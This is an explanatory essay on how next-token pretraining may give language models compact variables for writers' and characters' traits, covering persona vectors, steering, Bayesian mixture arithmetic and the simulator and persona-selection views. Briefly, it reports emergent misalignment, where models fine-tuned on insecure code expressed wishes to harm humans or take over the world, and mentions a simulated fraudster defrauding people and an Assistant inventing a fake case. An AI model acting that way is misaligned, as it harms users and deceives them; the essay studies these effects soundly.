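# Why pretraining on human-written text gives language models compact variables for authors and characters

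## What is claimed, and the terms needed to judge it

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. The models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude learn to do this from a huge amount of writing, most of it by people. What a person writes next depends partly on what sort of person they are. Some researchers have concluded that this training gives a network internal variables for the traits of writers and characters, such as honesty and malice, and that these variables are few and simple. If they are right, a chatbot's character may depend on a few quantities that anyone with access to the network can measure and change.

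The claim is easiest to state with a text that stops short:

> I found my neighbour's wallet on the path this morning. There was a lot of cash inside, so I

Suppose a passage describes its writer finding a neighbour's wallet with cash in it. An honest writer would return it, a malicious writer would keep the cash and give back the empty wallet, and a deferential writer would ask her father what to do and follow his advice. (*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) also uses a lost wallet, to show how an evil character would answer a request for advice.) The passage alone doesn't settle which of the three is writing, but the paragraph before it might. Someone who has just boasted about short-changing a customer, for example, will probably not return the cash. According to the claim, a network trained on enough text carries a quantity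 that tracks the writer's honesty, and the same quantity is at work when the subject is a tax return or a used car. The claim is also that there are only a few such quantities, that each corresponds to a straight line through the network's internal states, and that whether a chatbot later built from the network behaves well or badly depends on the values of these quantities.

Andreas (2022) was the first to state the underlying idea clearly, in *Language Models as Agent Models*. He argued that while predicting the next word, a model can infer and represent properties of the agent who probably produced the text so far, and that these representations then influence what the model generates, much as a person's intentions influence what they say.

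### Prediction and its price

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each point, it uses all the preceding tokens to assign a probability to every token that might come next. Training penalizes the model by the log loss, which is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. This loss is measured in bits.

Suppose that after "so I" the model gives probability 1/2 to "returned", 1/4 to "asked" and 1/8 to "kept", and spreads the last 1/8 over everything else. The loss is then 1 bit if the next word is "returned", 2 bits if it is "asked" and 3 bits if it is "kept". Now suppose the boast about the customer comes before the passage, and the model raises the probability of "kept" to 1/2. The loss on "kept" falls from 3 bits to 1. But the extra probability has to come from other words, including "returned", so the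 loss is higher if the model has misjudged an honest writer and the next word is "returned".

*Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) explains that an encoder using a model's probabilities can store a text in almost exactly as many bits as the model's total log loss on it. Training for low log loss is therefore the same as training for short files, which is one reason people in the field talk so much about compression. But short files do not imply a small or simple model. In the paper's experiments, the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 compressed a gigabyte of Wikipedia to 8.9% of its size, but with the model's parameters included, the total was about fourteen times the size of the original. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) adds that the mathematical correspondence between prediction and compression does not yet give guarantees about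 any concrete large language model. Whether a model has few internal variables is a separate question that the training objective alone cannot settle.

Developers call this first and longest phase of training pretraining, and its product a base model. A base model continues any kind of document, so it may well follow a question with four more questions. Post-training then shapes its replies with demonstrations, preferences or rewards. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes the resulting network as still writing the lines of a character, the Assistant, whose turns alternate with the user's. A character, or persona, is any speaker whose behaviour the model predicts, whether a real person, a figure in a novel or the Assistant.

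The wallet passage doesn't mention the writer's honesty, but that honesty influences how the text continues. Statisticians call such a quantity a latent variable. An author variable is its counterpart inside the model, a quantity that tracks a trait of whoever is producing the text. Many author variables would have nothing to do with values. For example, a model could predict text better by tracking that a writer is Scottish, fond of emoji, or good at chemistry. A value disposition is a broad tendency in what a character pursues or respects, such as honesty or malice, and evidence about style or skill does not automatically apply to value dispositions.

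### What a direction is

Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks that process text in layers. For each token, a transformer keeps a running list of numbers called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this list as the sum of the token's initial encoding and the outputs of all the layers so far. Each layer computes its output from the current list and adds that output to it. The list has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. Its values at a given layer are the token's activations, and one can picture them as a point in a space with one dimension per entry.

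Elhage and colleagues also point out that rotating this whole space, together with the weights that read from it and write to it, would not change the model's behavior. So there is no special reason for entry 1,407 to represent honesty by itself. If honesty has a simple representation, it is a direction, a vector that combines many entries in fixed proportions.

Suppose each text produces just two activations, which average (4, 5) over texts by malicious writers and (1, 1) over texts by honest ones. Subtracting gives (3, 4), which has length 5, and dividing by the length gives the direction (0.6, 0.8). We score a new text for malice by multiplying its first activation by 0.6 and its second by 0.8, then adding the results. The honest average scores 1.4 and the malicious average 6.4. A text at (2, 2) scores 2.8, nearer the honest end. A text at (6, −1) is far from (2, 2) but also scores 2.8,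 because the two differ in something other than malice. Adding three times the direction to the text at (2, 2) pushes it towards malice, moving it to (3.8, 4.4) and raising its score to 5.8.

The vector (3, 4) is a persona vector, the mean activations with a trait minus the mean activations without it. Steering means adding a multiple of this vector to the activations while the model generates text. Scoring takes less work, and researchers often do it with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on activations. But scoring is weaker evidence, because a good score shows that the information is present, while only an intervention such as steering shows that the information affects the output. Here, a trait counts as linearly represented only if moving the activations along one such vector changes the trait.

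### Three meanings of "compact"

People who call a model's variables for character compact may mean any of three things, and much confusion comes from running them together.

Calling these variables compact may mean that characters differ along only a few dimensions. To test this, researchers compute a vector for each of a few hundred characters and count the independent axes needed to describe how the vectors differ. They usually use principal component analysis, which finds the axis along which the vectors spread out most, then the next one at right angles to it, and so on. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) did this for 275 roles in three chat models and needed between 4 and 19 components, depending on the model, to cover 70% of the variance (the total spread). *Where is the Mind?* (2026) contrasts such a result with the opposite extreme, a space of personas with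 as many dimensions as the residual stream.

They may mean that one trait is one direction, as in the arithmetic above.

The claim may also mean that one variable shifts many behaviours. The best-known case is emergent misalignment, the broad harmful behaviour that appears after developers fine-tune a model (train it a little further) on a narrow set of bad examples. Marks and colleagues describe models that learned to write insecure code and then expressed a desire to harm humans or take over the world. A single variable for malice would explain this, because training that raised it to produce insecure code would also raise it in every other context.

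None of these implies the others. For example, characters could be laid out on a flat sheet, so that two numbers describe each of them, with the malicious ones in the middle and everyone else around the edge. The variation would have two dimensions, but no direction would represent malice, because malice rises and then falls along any straight line through the middle.

Traits can also each have a linear direction without the space of characters being compact. A residual stream with thousands of entries has room for a thousand traits, each with its own direction at right angles to the rest, and characters who varied freely on all of them would need a thousand dimensions. A milder version of this appears in real data. *Personality Latents* (2026) fits a vector to an individual from that person's own writing while keeping the language model frozen. A linear probe could find a direction for each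 axis of the Myers-Briggs personality test, but those directions were not the main source of variation between people. *When Cosine Similarity Fails to Reflect Linearly Accessible Structure in Dialogue Models* (2026) likewise found that the directions recovered by linear probes do not line up with the directions of greatest variance. These results show that someone who counts the leading dimensions may be counting something other than the traits of interest, but they do not show that the space is large.

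A model might have both few dimensions and tidy directions for traits without either having much effect on its output. Geng, Abend and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs*, extracted directions for 385 traits from one chat model, Qwen 2.5-7B-Instruct. Two axes, roughly intellectual competence and social warmth, covered 59% of the variance, and the pattern of which traits go together matched the pattern in millions of human ratings of fictional characters. Geng and colleagues say they did not test whether the model uses this geometry. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, studied a simpler judgment, whether a statement is true, using statements with and without a "not". Linear probes could read the truth from every model's activations at or near the highest possible accuracy, yet several base models did not use it in their answers. Truth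 is not a character trait, but a model could likewise represent honesty or malice in a form that a probe can read without acting on it.

One variable can also shift many behaviours without the other two kinds of compactness. A network might encode "this writer means harm" as a complicated nonlinear function of its activations, with no single direction corresponding to it. That variable could change the advice about wallets, the quality of the code and the tone of a love letter, while characters could still differ in hundreds of other ways, such as dialect, trade and century.

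### The explanation in five steps

The argument that leads from next-token prediction to a chatbot with a few adjustable traits has five steps, and each can fail even if all the earlier ones hold. The conclusion can also be right when the argument is wrong. For example, if a direction steers a model, it does so even if the argument that was supposed to predict it fails.

1. Prediction rewards inferring the writer. A model that works out who is probably writing gets a lower log loss than one that doesn't. This would be false if honest and malicious writers, starting from the same opening, went on to write much the same things. It would be true but idle if the difference came to so few bits that a network had better uses for its capacity, such as grammar or the names of capital cities.

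2. A few shared variables suffice. The summary of past text that is enough for the best possible prediction of what follows goes by the name of predictive vector, or belief state. It has to cover topic, syntax, plot and a great deal else, and the claim here is only that the part about the writer is small. (In ordinary chat replies, the persona components that Lu and colleagues found explained between 19.4% and 33.6% of all the variance in the activations.) What would refute it is a world in which honesty about money is no guide to honesty at work or in marriage. Separate variables would then predict better than a shared one, and the count would climb with every new setting that researchers tried.

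3. The variables become linear. Training might store a trait along a curve, or in a different direction for every context, and then a single vector would miss most of it. The natural check is to see whether non-linear methods find and control traits that linear ones cannot. *Extracting Persona Subspaces Through Iterative Nullspace Projection For Modulation* (2026) compared the two kinds of probe in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on five properties of the model's replies: Chinese, emoji, refusal, frustration and capitals. They did about equally well on all but Chinese, which the non-linear probe amplified roughly 50% more strongly. That is mildly good news for linearity, though most of the five have little to do with values.

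4. Post-training reuses the variables. On this view developers who build an assistant mostly adjust quantities that pretraining has already put in place. In support, Moskvoretskii and colleagues found that persona vectors from very early in pretraining still steer the finished chat model. Step 4 would fail if such vectors had no effect on chat models, or if post-training built fresh variables that did the real work. There is a less obvious way for it to fail: the variable might survive while the answers stop depending on it, or come to depend on it differently. Laubrock has examples in both directions. For negated statements, post-training repaired answers that had ignored the truth. For the question whether a person or an AI had written a German text, it made the answers on average worse at telling the two apart, although probes separated them well. Anyone who wants to test this step therefore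 has to look at the use of a variable as well as its presence.

5. The pattern continues as models grow. This is the least secure of the five, since a larger network can afford more variables, and separate ones for honesty about money and honesty at work will pay for themselves if they save even a fraction of a bit. The refutation would be a trend within a family of models: more dimensions needed for value dispositions as size goes up, or a push along one direction that moves fewer and fewer behaviours. Longer post-training could break the pattern too. Marks and colleagues expect that scaling it up massively would give models the opportunity to acquire goal-directed behaviour that owes nothing to any character from pretraining. They had not noticed their persona account predicting any worse over 2025, a year in which post-training grew a good deal, but they offer that as an impression and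 not as a measurement.

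## Calculating what a model gains by inferring the writer

The first step of the explanation is a claim about bits, so we can check it with arithmetic before looking inside any network.

### The mixture formula

Go back to the neighbour's wallet, and suppose every writer in the world is either honest or malicious. A model has read a page of text and has reached the words "so I". If it knew the writer was honest, it would give "returned" a probability of 0.8, and if it knew she was malicious, 0.1. It doesn't know, but the page makes it 70% likely that she is honest. The right probability for "returned" is then 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.59. In general:

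P(next token | text) = sum over types of [ P(next token | type, text) × P(type | text) ]

This is the rule that the probability of an event is the sum of the probabilities of the different ways it can happen. It assumes nothing about language or neural networks. The second factor is the posterior probability of the type, meaning its probability after the model has read the text. We calculate it with Bayes' rule. Each type starts with a prior probability, its share of the writers in the training data. For each new token, we multiply each type's probability by the probability that a writer of that type would write that token next, then rescale the results so that they add up to one.

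How much can this be worth? Statisticians use the word entropy for the average log loss of the best possible prediction. Knowing the writer's type can lower the entropy of the next token or leave it alone, but on average it can't raise it. The gain is:

entropy when the model ignores the type − entropy when it knows the type

This difference is the mutual information between the type and the token, and it is the most a model can gain by inferring the trait at that point in the text. It is close to zero after "once upon a", because honest and malicious writers both write "time" next, but it is large after "so I", where their next words are more likely to differ.

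### Honest writers and careless ones

Suppose half of all writers are honest, and 95% of their statements are true. The other half are careless, and 50% of their statements are true. For simplicity, assume that the model predicts only whether each statement will be true, and that a writer's statements are independent given the writer's type.

A model that doesn't use the writer's type gives every statement a 0.725 chance of being true. Its loss is 0.46 bits when the statement is true and 1.86 bits when it is false, for an average of 0.849 bits per statement. A model given the type has an average loss of 0.286 bits per statement on honest writers and 1 bit on careless ones, whose statements are true half the time. Its average across both types is 0.643 bits. The type therefore carries about 0.21 bits of information about each statement.

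Nobody tells the model the type, so it has to work it out. A true statement multiplies the odds on honesty by 0.95/0.5, or 1.9. A false one multiplies them by 0.05/0.5, or 0.1. Suppose a document opens with three true statements and then a false one:

| Read so far | Probability that the writer is honest | Probability that the next statement is true |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| One true | 0.66 | 0.79 |
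| Two true | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| Three true | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| Three true, one false | 0.41 | 0.68 |

A single falsehood outweighs the evidence from three truths, because honest writers so rarely produce one. It also adds heavily to the inferring model's loss, which is 4.25 bits on these four statements, compared with 3.25 for a model that ignores the writer. Inferring the writer can therefore increase the loss on a short, unlucky document, and the case for it rests on averages over longer ones.

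Over 20 statements, a model that ignores the writer has an average loss of 17.0 bits, and one that knows the type from the start has an average loss of 12.9, a difference of 4.1. A model that has to learn the type keeps at least 3.1 bits of that gain, because learning the type adds at most one bit of loss in total. The probability this model gives to a whole document is half the probability under the honest type plus half the probability under the careless type, so it is at least half the probability under the true type. Halving a probability adds exactly one bit of loss. The bound holds for every document, however long and however misleading its opening. If a type made up only a thousandth of writers, the same argument would limit the added loss from having to recognise it to log₂ 1000, or about 10 bits.

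These gains are small. If a statement is 15 tokens long, 3.1 bits over 20 statements is about a hundredth of a bit per token. The example also labels each statement as true or false, which real text doesn't do. A network that can't tell true statements from false ones gets no evidence about the writer's honesty from them, so inferring honesty would probably improve its predictions only after it has learned many facts.

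### Which traits pay

Learning a trait takes a fixed number of bits, but the benefit grows each time the model uses the trait. With the numbers above, the guaranteed saving is 0.03 bits after 5 statements, 3.1 after 20 and 19.5 after 100.

A trait that matters only once in a document saves nothing. If a letter mentions its writer's blood group in one sentence, the model has no evidence of it before that sentence and no use for it afterwards. A trait that comes up rarely saves little, even if it completely determines the token each time. For example, if a writer supports one of two equally popular football teams and names the team twice, the first mention takes one bit to encode whatever the model does. Remembering the team reduces the second mention from one bit to zero, so the total saving is one bit. Honesty in the toy population is a much weaker guide at any one point, but it applies 20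 times and saves three times as much.

The model's gain from inferring a trait is roughly proportional to how often the trait matters across a document. The same goes for the whole training set, since a trait that matters in only one document out of a thousand gives a thousandth of the gain when averaged over all documents. The model therefore gains more from inferring broad dispositions than narrow facts about a person. Honesty counts as a broad disposition only if truthful writers form a cluster, meaning that they are honest about most things. The calculation relies on this assumption without proving it.

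Two kinds of experiment suggest that information about the source of a text helps a model predict it in practice. *A Stylometric Application of Large Language Models* (2025) trained a separate GPT-2, a small early language model, on each of eight authors. Each model had lower loss on unseen text by its own author than the other seven models did, so comparing losses identified the author every time. The advantage shrank when the texts contained only content words or only function words ("the", "of", "but"), and the authors were barely distinguishable from sequences of parts of speech. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) put each document's web address before its text and found that the model then needed less data. Topic labels generated by another model worked about as well as addresses, so the benefit seems to come from knowing what kind of document it is,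 and the writer is only part of that.

### Early evidence that networks do this

Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, trained a recurrent network with 4,096 units on 82 million Amazon product reviews. A recurrent network reads text in order and carries a running state. This one was trained only to predict the next byte and was given no star ratings. The researchers then found a single unit that tracked whether the review was favourable. That unit alone classified IMDB film reviews with 92.30% accuracy, compared with 92.88% for all 4,096 units together. Fixing the unit at its positive extreme made the network write favourable reviews, and fixing it at the negative extreme made it write complaints, though a few of these contained a kind sentence.

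We would expect this from the arithmetic, since a reviewer's attitude affects nearly every sentence of a review. But an attitude to one product isn't much of a character trait, because someone who hates a kettle may love a toaster.

Xie, Liang and colleagues made the mixture formula itself the explanation of something models do. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2021) deals with in-context learning, the ability of a language model to pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt. In their account, each training document has a hidden "concept" that governs how its tokens follow one another, and a model has to infer the concept to predict well. Examples in a prompt then work as evidence about a concept. Xie and colleagues proved that if the concepts differ enough, the odds against every wrong one grow exponentially with the number of examples. (The toy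 population behaves in the same way. An average statement by an honest writer supplies 0.71 bits of evidence against the careless type, so the odds grow by a factor of about 1.6 each time.)

They also built an artificial training set of 1,000 documents from five concepts. Transformers trained on it learned from examples in the prompt, and did better with more examples and longer ones. This ability did not appear when the training data had only one concept, which left nothing to infer, or when the data contained every possible transition between tokens but in random order. The transformers also failed on concepts that were absent from training. Transformers with 12 and 16 layers reached the same loss on unseen documents, but the 16-layer model was right on 85% of prompts and the 12-layer model on 81%. Two models can therefore predict equally well on average and still differ in how well they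 use the evidence for a hidden variable.

Andreas replaced concepts with authors, imagining an encyclopedia written by three types of author: A-types believe one set of propositions, B-types believe another, and O-types believe everything in both sets, contradictions included. He trained a small recurrent network on 10,000 short articles without author labels. A linear probe recovered the type of author from the network's state at the fifth token with 98% accuracy. When he started the network from the average state for A-type articles, it generated A-type propositions 89% of the time. So the network both inferred the author and used the result. The demonstration is very clean, partly because the encyclopedia is so simple. An A-type author in it is just a list of sentences, so no experiment on it could distinguish a model that represents authors from one that has memorized which sentences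 go together.

*When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues, 2025) later varied how much a model gains by inferring what produced a document, and measured the effect on that inference. The documents were generated from artificial grammars, with five hidden binary choices determining which of 32 sets of rules produced each one. Some models were trained on the documents alone, while others were trained with labels for some or all of the choices in front of half their documents. As the formula implies, loss was much lower when the labels were available at test time.

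When tested without labels, models trained without them inferred the hidden choices better than models trained with them. After only five tokens, linear probes could recover the choices from the models trained without labels, but probes on models trained with three or five labels performed at about chance. Most of this gap had closed by 50 or 100 tokens. Given a five-token opening, the models trained without labels finished the sequence grammatically 81% of the time, while the models trained with all five labels never did. This is good evidence that networks learn to infer a hidden variable because prediction requires it, and learn to infer it less well when they are given its value.

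Yet Higuchi and colleagues found no significant difference in average loss between the two groups when neither had labels. The label-trained models did very badly on the first five tokens, but this barely raised their average loss over a whole document. That fits the calculation that uncertainty about the type adds little loss, mostly at the beginning. It also means that pretraining may put strong pressure on a model to identify the writer eventually, but little pressure to do so quickly.

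### Real authors and invented characters

Models trained on ordinary text can infer a good deal about the people who write it. *SPARC* (2026) describes an experiment by Staab and colleagues on 520 real Reddit profiles, in which pretrained models inferred personal attributes without relying on memorized text. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025), a review, reports a method that applies Bayes' rule roughly as above, using the probabilities Llama3-70B assigns to a disputed text to choose among candidate authors. With ten candidates and one writing sample from each, the method picked the right author about 85% of the time on film reviews and blogs.

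Both results are based on model outputs. *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (2026) instead examined the running state that some language models keep as they process text. Using only this state, a decoder estimated the ages of authors it had not seen before with an average error of 6.56 years, compared with 11.30 years for always guessing the median age. It also predicted sex, relationship status and education better than always guessing the most common answer. However, the 300 authors were invented people played by language models, whose comments may well signal age more stereotypically than real people's do.

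The experiment in *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (G., 2026) comes closest to observing the mixture formula at work in a large model. G. prompted the chat model Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct to be each of 22 characters, including a librarian, a pirate, a dragon and Shakespeare, and had each one summarize 30 news articles in a sentence apiece. He then showed the summaries to the model under each character in turn, and under its default Assistant character, and asked whether it had written them.

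Characters claimed to have written their own summaries with an average probability of 0.78, and no other character claimed a summary with a higher probability than the one that wrote it. Claims between different characters were lopsided. For example, the pirate claimed the dragon's summaries with a probability of 0.97, but the dragon claimed the pirate's with a probability of 0.30. The more uncertain the Assistant was about each next word of a character's text, compared with the character itself, the less often it claimed the text (a correlation of −0.81).

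G. also measured the log loss, which he calls surprise, on each token. He prompted the model to play a noir detective, a pirate captain and a drill sergeant, and asked each a question about looking at the stars. He then fed each answer back twice, once under the prompt that had produced it and once under a generic assistant prompt. Over the first 20 tokens, the average loss was two to three times as high under the generic prompt, but the gap had narrowed considerably by token 80. We would see this pattern if the model started out predicting the Assistant's words and gradually inferred from the text that the speaker was, say, a pirate.

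More specifically, the mixture formula predicts that the extra loss, added up over the whole answer, should stop growing once the model has identified the speaker and should never exceed a limit set by the prior, such as 10 bits for a one-in-a-thousand type. G.'s running averages for three characters are compatible with such a limit but don't establish one. He calls the Bayesian reading speculative, and one of his results is evidence against its simplest form. If a pirate character decided whether it had written a text by comparing itself with the real author, the pirate's uncertainty relative to the author's should predict its answers. For the most distinctive characters, uncertainty relative to the Assistant's predicts the answers better, as if the Assistant were the only alternative they could consider. What he calls the simulator picture, in which a pretrained model weighs many possible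 characters, doesn't predict this by itself. His model had also been through post-training, so the experiment provides little evidence about what pretraining alone produces.

### Surface cues or traits

One objection to all of this evidence is that the model may never infer anything about the writer, and may only have learned that certain words and phrases occur together.

In the toy population the objection is correct. A model needs only a tally of true and false statements, because the probability that the writer is honest is a function of that tally. Tracking the tally and tracking the probability lead to identical predictions, so training can't favour either. *Generalization Bounds for Transformer-Based Next-Token Prediction in a Language Model* (2026) makes a similar point about statistical theory. If a story is set in a bar and the bar still affects the wording pages later, a statistician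 can say that the document has a hidden context, or that the early word "bar" has a long-range effect on later words. The mixture formula gives the best prediction but doesn't show which of these descriptions fits the network that makes it.

Surface cues also predict labels well in real text. The sentiment unit that Radford and colleagues found was only slightly more accurate than an older classifier based on sequences of up to three words (92.30% against 91.87%). On a large set of Yelp reviews, a classifier using common word sequences of up to five words did slightly better than their whole network (95.64% against 95.22%). Because counting phrases works this well, a network's accuracy on a label can't show that it has found something deeper.

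Copying is another shallow explanation for what looks like inference about the writer. Models make more mistakes after a context full of mistakes, but they could do so by repeating those mistakes, without inferring that the writer is bad at the subject. *Pigeonholing* (2026) tested seven models on hard multiple-choice science questions and found that over 75% of their wrong answers repeated a wrong answer already in the context.

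Copying is a weaker explanation for the results of a different task. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a table of words and numbers and asked them to keep a running total as new words came in. They rewrote the conversation history so that a chosen share of the model's earlier totals was wrong. The larger that share, the worse the model did at turn 100. They scored only whether the model had updated its last total correctly, so an old mistake did not count against it again. Repeating an earlier answer would also rarely look like a natural next step. The result fits the idea that the model infers it is writing as someone who gets sums wrong. The effect persisted in larger models but not in models that reason at length before answering, so later training can stop a model from acting on whatever it infers.

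An experiment can separate a trait from its cues only by changing one while holding the other fixed. *When Agents Shop for You* (Alavi and Nozari, 2026) did this for the most a shopper will pay for headphones. One copy of Claude Haiku 4.5 played a shopper from a short character sketch that gave no budget. Another copy played the sales assistant, and a third read the conversation and estimated the shopper's limit. The sketches ranged from a graduate student with little money, to whom the researchers assigned a limit of $50, to an audiophile with a limit of $500. On average, the estimate rose by $1.00 for every extra dollar in the assigned limit.

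They then took occupation, possessions, lifestyle and talk of personal finances out of the finished conversations, leaving only what the shopper asked about, compared and decided. The estimate still rose by $0.93 per dollar. Separately, they rewrote the sketches without any financial words and ran the conversations again, and the figure fell to $0.85. It was only $0.21 when the shopper had a secret numerical budget and no character. So most of the signal was in how the shopper behaved, and it remained without the most obvious vocabulary.

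I would put some weight on this, but the removal was incomplete, since some of the edited conversations still open with a request for something "reasonably priced". The same model also wrote, edited and read all the conversations, so it may have been recognising its own conventions for playing a student or an audiophile. Using a different model as the reader, or real shoppers in place of simulated ones, would address this second problem.

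The opposite manipulation keeps the cue and changes the trait. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) used texts whose style does not match the writer's age, and found that six frontier models misjudged the writers' ages with badly calibrated confidence. In ordinary text, formal prose and older writers go together, so web data can't show which of them a model is tracking. These errors don't show that the models infer nothing about authors, because a formal style is evidence of age and a model that follows the mixture formula would use it. But when a variable follows style this closely, raising it will produce formal prose along with whatever else goes with age, so a researcher can't use it to change age alone.

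None of these experiments tests honesty or malice. A test of honesty would need documents in which the writer's dishonesty shows early, on one subject such as the mileage of a used car, and affects a later passage on another, such as a tax return, with no vocabulary shared between the two. The researcher would match honest and dishonest openings for topic, tone and formality, then measure the model's loss on the tax passage after each. A model that had inferred something about the writer would predict the passage better after the writer's own opening, while one that only matched phrases would do equally well after either.

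## Telling apart authors, characters and the network that simulates them

The calculations so far gave each document a single writer with a single level of honesty. A lot of text isn't like that. Novels, interviews and court transcripts contain several speakers, and some of them lie while others tell the truth. Take this passage:

> Tom counted the notes, two hundred pounds, and put them in his coat. Then he took the wallet next door. "I found this on the path," he told Mrs Kaur. "I'm afraid it was empty."

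### Author, narrator, liar and Assistant

Suppose a novelist called Ruth wrote the story. She is the real author, and she may be scrupulous about other people's money. Tom is a character, and he is lying, but Ruth deceived nobody by inventing him. The narrator is the voice that reports what Tom did with the notes. This narrator is reliable, though Ruth could have chosen one who covers up for Tom.

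Now suppose a user asked a chatbot for a short scene about a dishonest neighbour, and this was the reply. The Assistant now tells the story in Ruth's place. It is also a character, because the network predicts its words in the same way as anyone else's. Tom's lie is not the Assistant's, just as it wasn't Ruth's. But if the user asks whether the scene comes from a real case, and the Assistant makes one up, that falsehood is the Assistant's own.

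A model that mixes up these speakers has a higher loss. Suppose the story later contains the words "The money was" twice, once from the narrator and once from Tom. The narrator will probably continue with "in" (as in "in his coat"), and Tom with "gone". Suppose also that a model that tracks the two speakers gives the more likely word a probability of 0.8 in each case and the other word 0.1. If the more likely word comes both times, this model has a total loss of 0.64 bits. A model that treats the whole passage as honest gives "in" 0.8 and "gone" 0.1 both times, so its loss is 3.64 bits. A model that gives each word 0.45 both times has a loss of 2.30 bits.

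So the model needs different values for Tom's honesty and the narrator's, but not necessarily separate machinery for each. One honesty variable could serve for both, as long as its value changed when the quotation marks opened and the network stored Tom's value and retrieved it when he next spoke, perhaps ten pages later.

A small experiment in *Where is the Mind?*, by Pierre Beckmann and Patrick Butlin, suggests that networks do reuse a variable in this way. They followed the chat model Qwen 3 32B through a conversation that gradually led the Assistant to talk as if it were a conscious being. They measured the activations along the Assistant Axis, the direction that best separates the default Assistant from other roles. Then they held the activations near the Assistant end of the axis, but only while the model was writing its own replies. This changed the readings on the replies, as intended,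 but left those on the user's words almost the same. The natural interpretation is that the axis describes the user during the user's turns and the Assistant during its own. Beckmann and Butlin call the result preliminary, and it comes from one conversation with one model.

Predicting what a liar will say and do also takes more than a low value for honesty. Suppose Mrs Kaur tells her sister that the wallet was empty. She makes the same false statement as Tom, but she believes it. If a neighbour produces a video of Tom pocketing the notes, Mrs Kaur will be astonished and Tom will make excuses. A model that tracked only whether each person's statements were true would predict the same reaction from both. To predict their different reactions, it has to track what happened, what each of them believes, and what each is willing to say.

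Marks and colleagues make a similar point with a story completed by the base model of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job, not knowing that he wants it himself, and he gives her a lukewarm reference. Marks and colleagues argue that writing this requires modeling what Linda and David each believe and want, as well as the story's implicit author. One good continuation is weak evidence, since treacherous colleagues are a common plot, but the list of things to model seems right.

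It is less clear how far a character's beliefs displace the network's own record of the facts. *Where is the Mind?* reports mixed findings. In one study, models that convincingly played historical figures kept largely the same internal representation of which claims were true. In another, a single direction encoded whether the model represented a claim as true or false, but where a claim fell along it depended on the character the model was playing. A researcher who finds a variable for truth therefore has to check whether it tracks what is true or what the current speaker thinks is true.

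### A rule and the things it produces

The distinction between the network and its characters owes much to *Simulators* (janus, 2022), an essay published under a pseudonym on a forum for AI safety researchers. Janus compares a language model to the laws of physics, which govern both a falling stone and a burglar's movements but have no aims of their own. A network like GPT is likewise a rule for continuing text. If we pick one of the tokens it predicts, add it to the text and keep applying the rule, agents with aims may appear in the text. Janus calls the rule a simulator and the things that appear simulacra.

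In most earlier work on AI safety, people imagined powerful AI as a system whose behaviour followed from a goal, so the system and the agent were the same thing. A language model, by contrast, is distinct from the agents it simulates. One scene can contain several agents who want opposite things, and all of them disappear when the scene ends. The network will continue a story in which the hero fails as readily as one in which he succeeds.

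Janus traces this to pretraining, during which the network only predicts text that already exists. It never generates anything whose consequences affect its loss, so training doesn't directly reward it for steering events towards an outcome. Janus concludes that a model whose objective is prediction can simulate agents with any aims and any level of competence up to the model's own, and calls this the prediction orthogonality thesis. A low loss on Tom's lines in our passage therefore shows that the network predicts lies well, but neither that nor a low loss on the narrator's lines would show whether the network itself is honest.

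Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, applied the idea to chatbots. They considered a base model whose hidden prompt describes a helpful assistant and gives some sample dialogue before the conversation begins. The most plausible continuation is what a person fitting that description would say next, so the model plays that part. As the conversation goes on, it adds to the description and may overwrite it, so a user can draw a chatbot into a role its designers never intended.

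Shanahan and colleagues compare a chatbot to an improviser and warn against picturing it as an actor who has studied one part. They illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A chatbot that "thinks of an object" can play without choosing one, by keeping each answer consistent with its earlier answers. When the player gives up, the chatbot names an object that fits, but if the player regenerates that reply, it will sometimes name a different object that fits equally well. A chatbot that first wrote its choice in hidden notes would avoid this. Shanahan and colleagues think that characters work in the same way, with many candidates remaining possible and the conversation gradually ruling them out. The mixture formula describes the same process, with types of speaker as the candidates and posterior probabilities as their weights.

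A person may say something false because she is mistaken, lying, or making things up without much thought. Shanahan and colleagues argue that only the last applies directly to a chatbot, because the network has no beliefs to be mistaken about and no intention to deceive. It can still play characters who have beliefs and intend to deceive. If developers froze a model's weights before Argentina won the World Cup in 2022, and the model now says that France are the champions, that is what we'd expect from a simulation of a knowledgeable person speaking before that final. Shanahan and colleagues also deny that a chatbot coaxed into making threats has revealed its true self, since it is "role-play all the way down".

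They concede that this matters less once the character can act. A simulated fraudster with a real email account can defraud real people, who are harmed whether or not anyone intended it.

### What the persona selection model adds

The persona selection model, as Marks and colleagues state it, has two parts. In pretraining, a network learns to simulate many characters, based on the real people, fictional figures and AI systems in its training text. Post-training then refines the network's model of one of these characters, the Assistant, and chatbot users mainly interact with that character. Marks and colleagues say these ideas aren't new and credit Andreas, janus, and Shanahan and colleagues, among others.

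Shanahan and colleagues deliberately concentrated on base models. Marks and colleagues mainly add the claim that the same picture holds after post-training. They explain emergent misalignment by treating each training example as evidence about what sort of character the Assistant is. Their account also makes it reasonable to talk about the Assistant's beliefs and values, as one would about Tom's, even if it is a mistake to talk about the network's.

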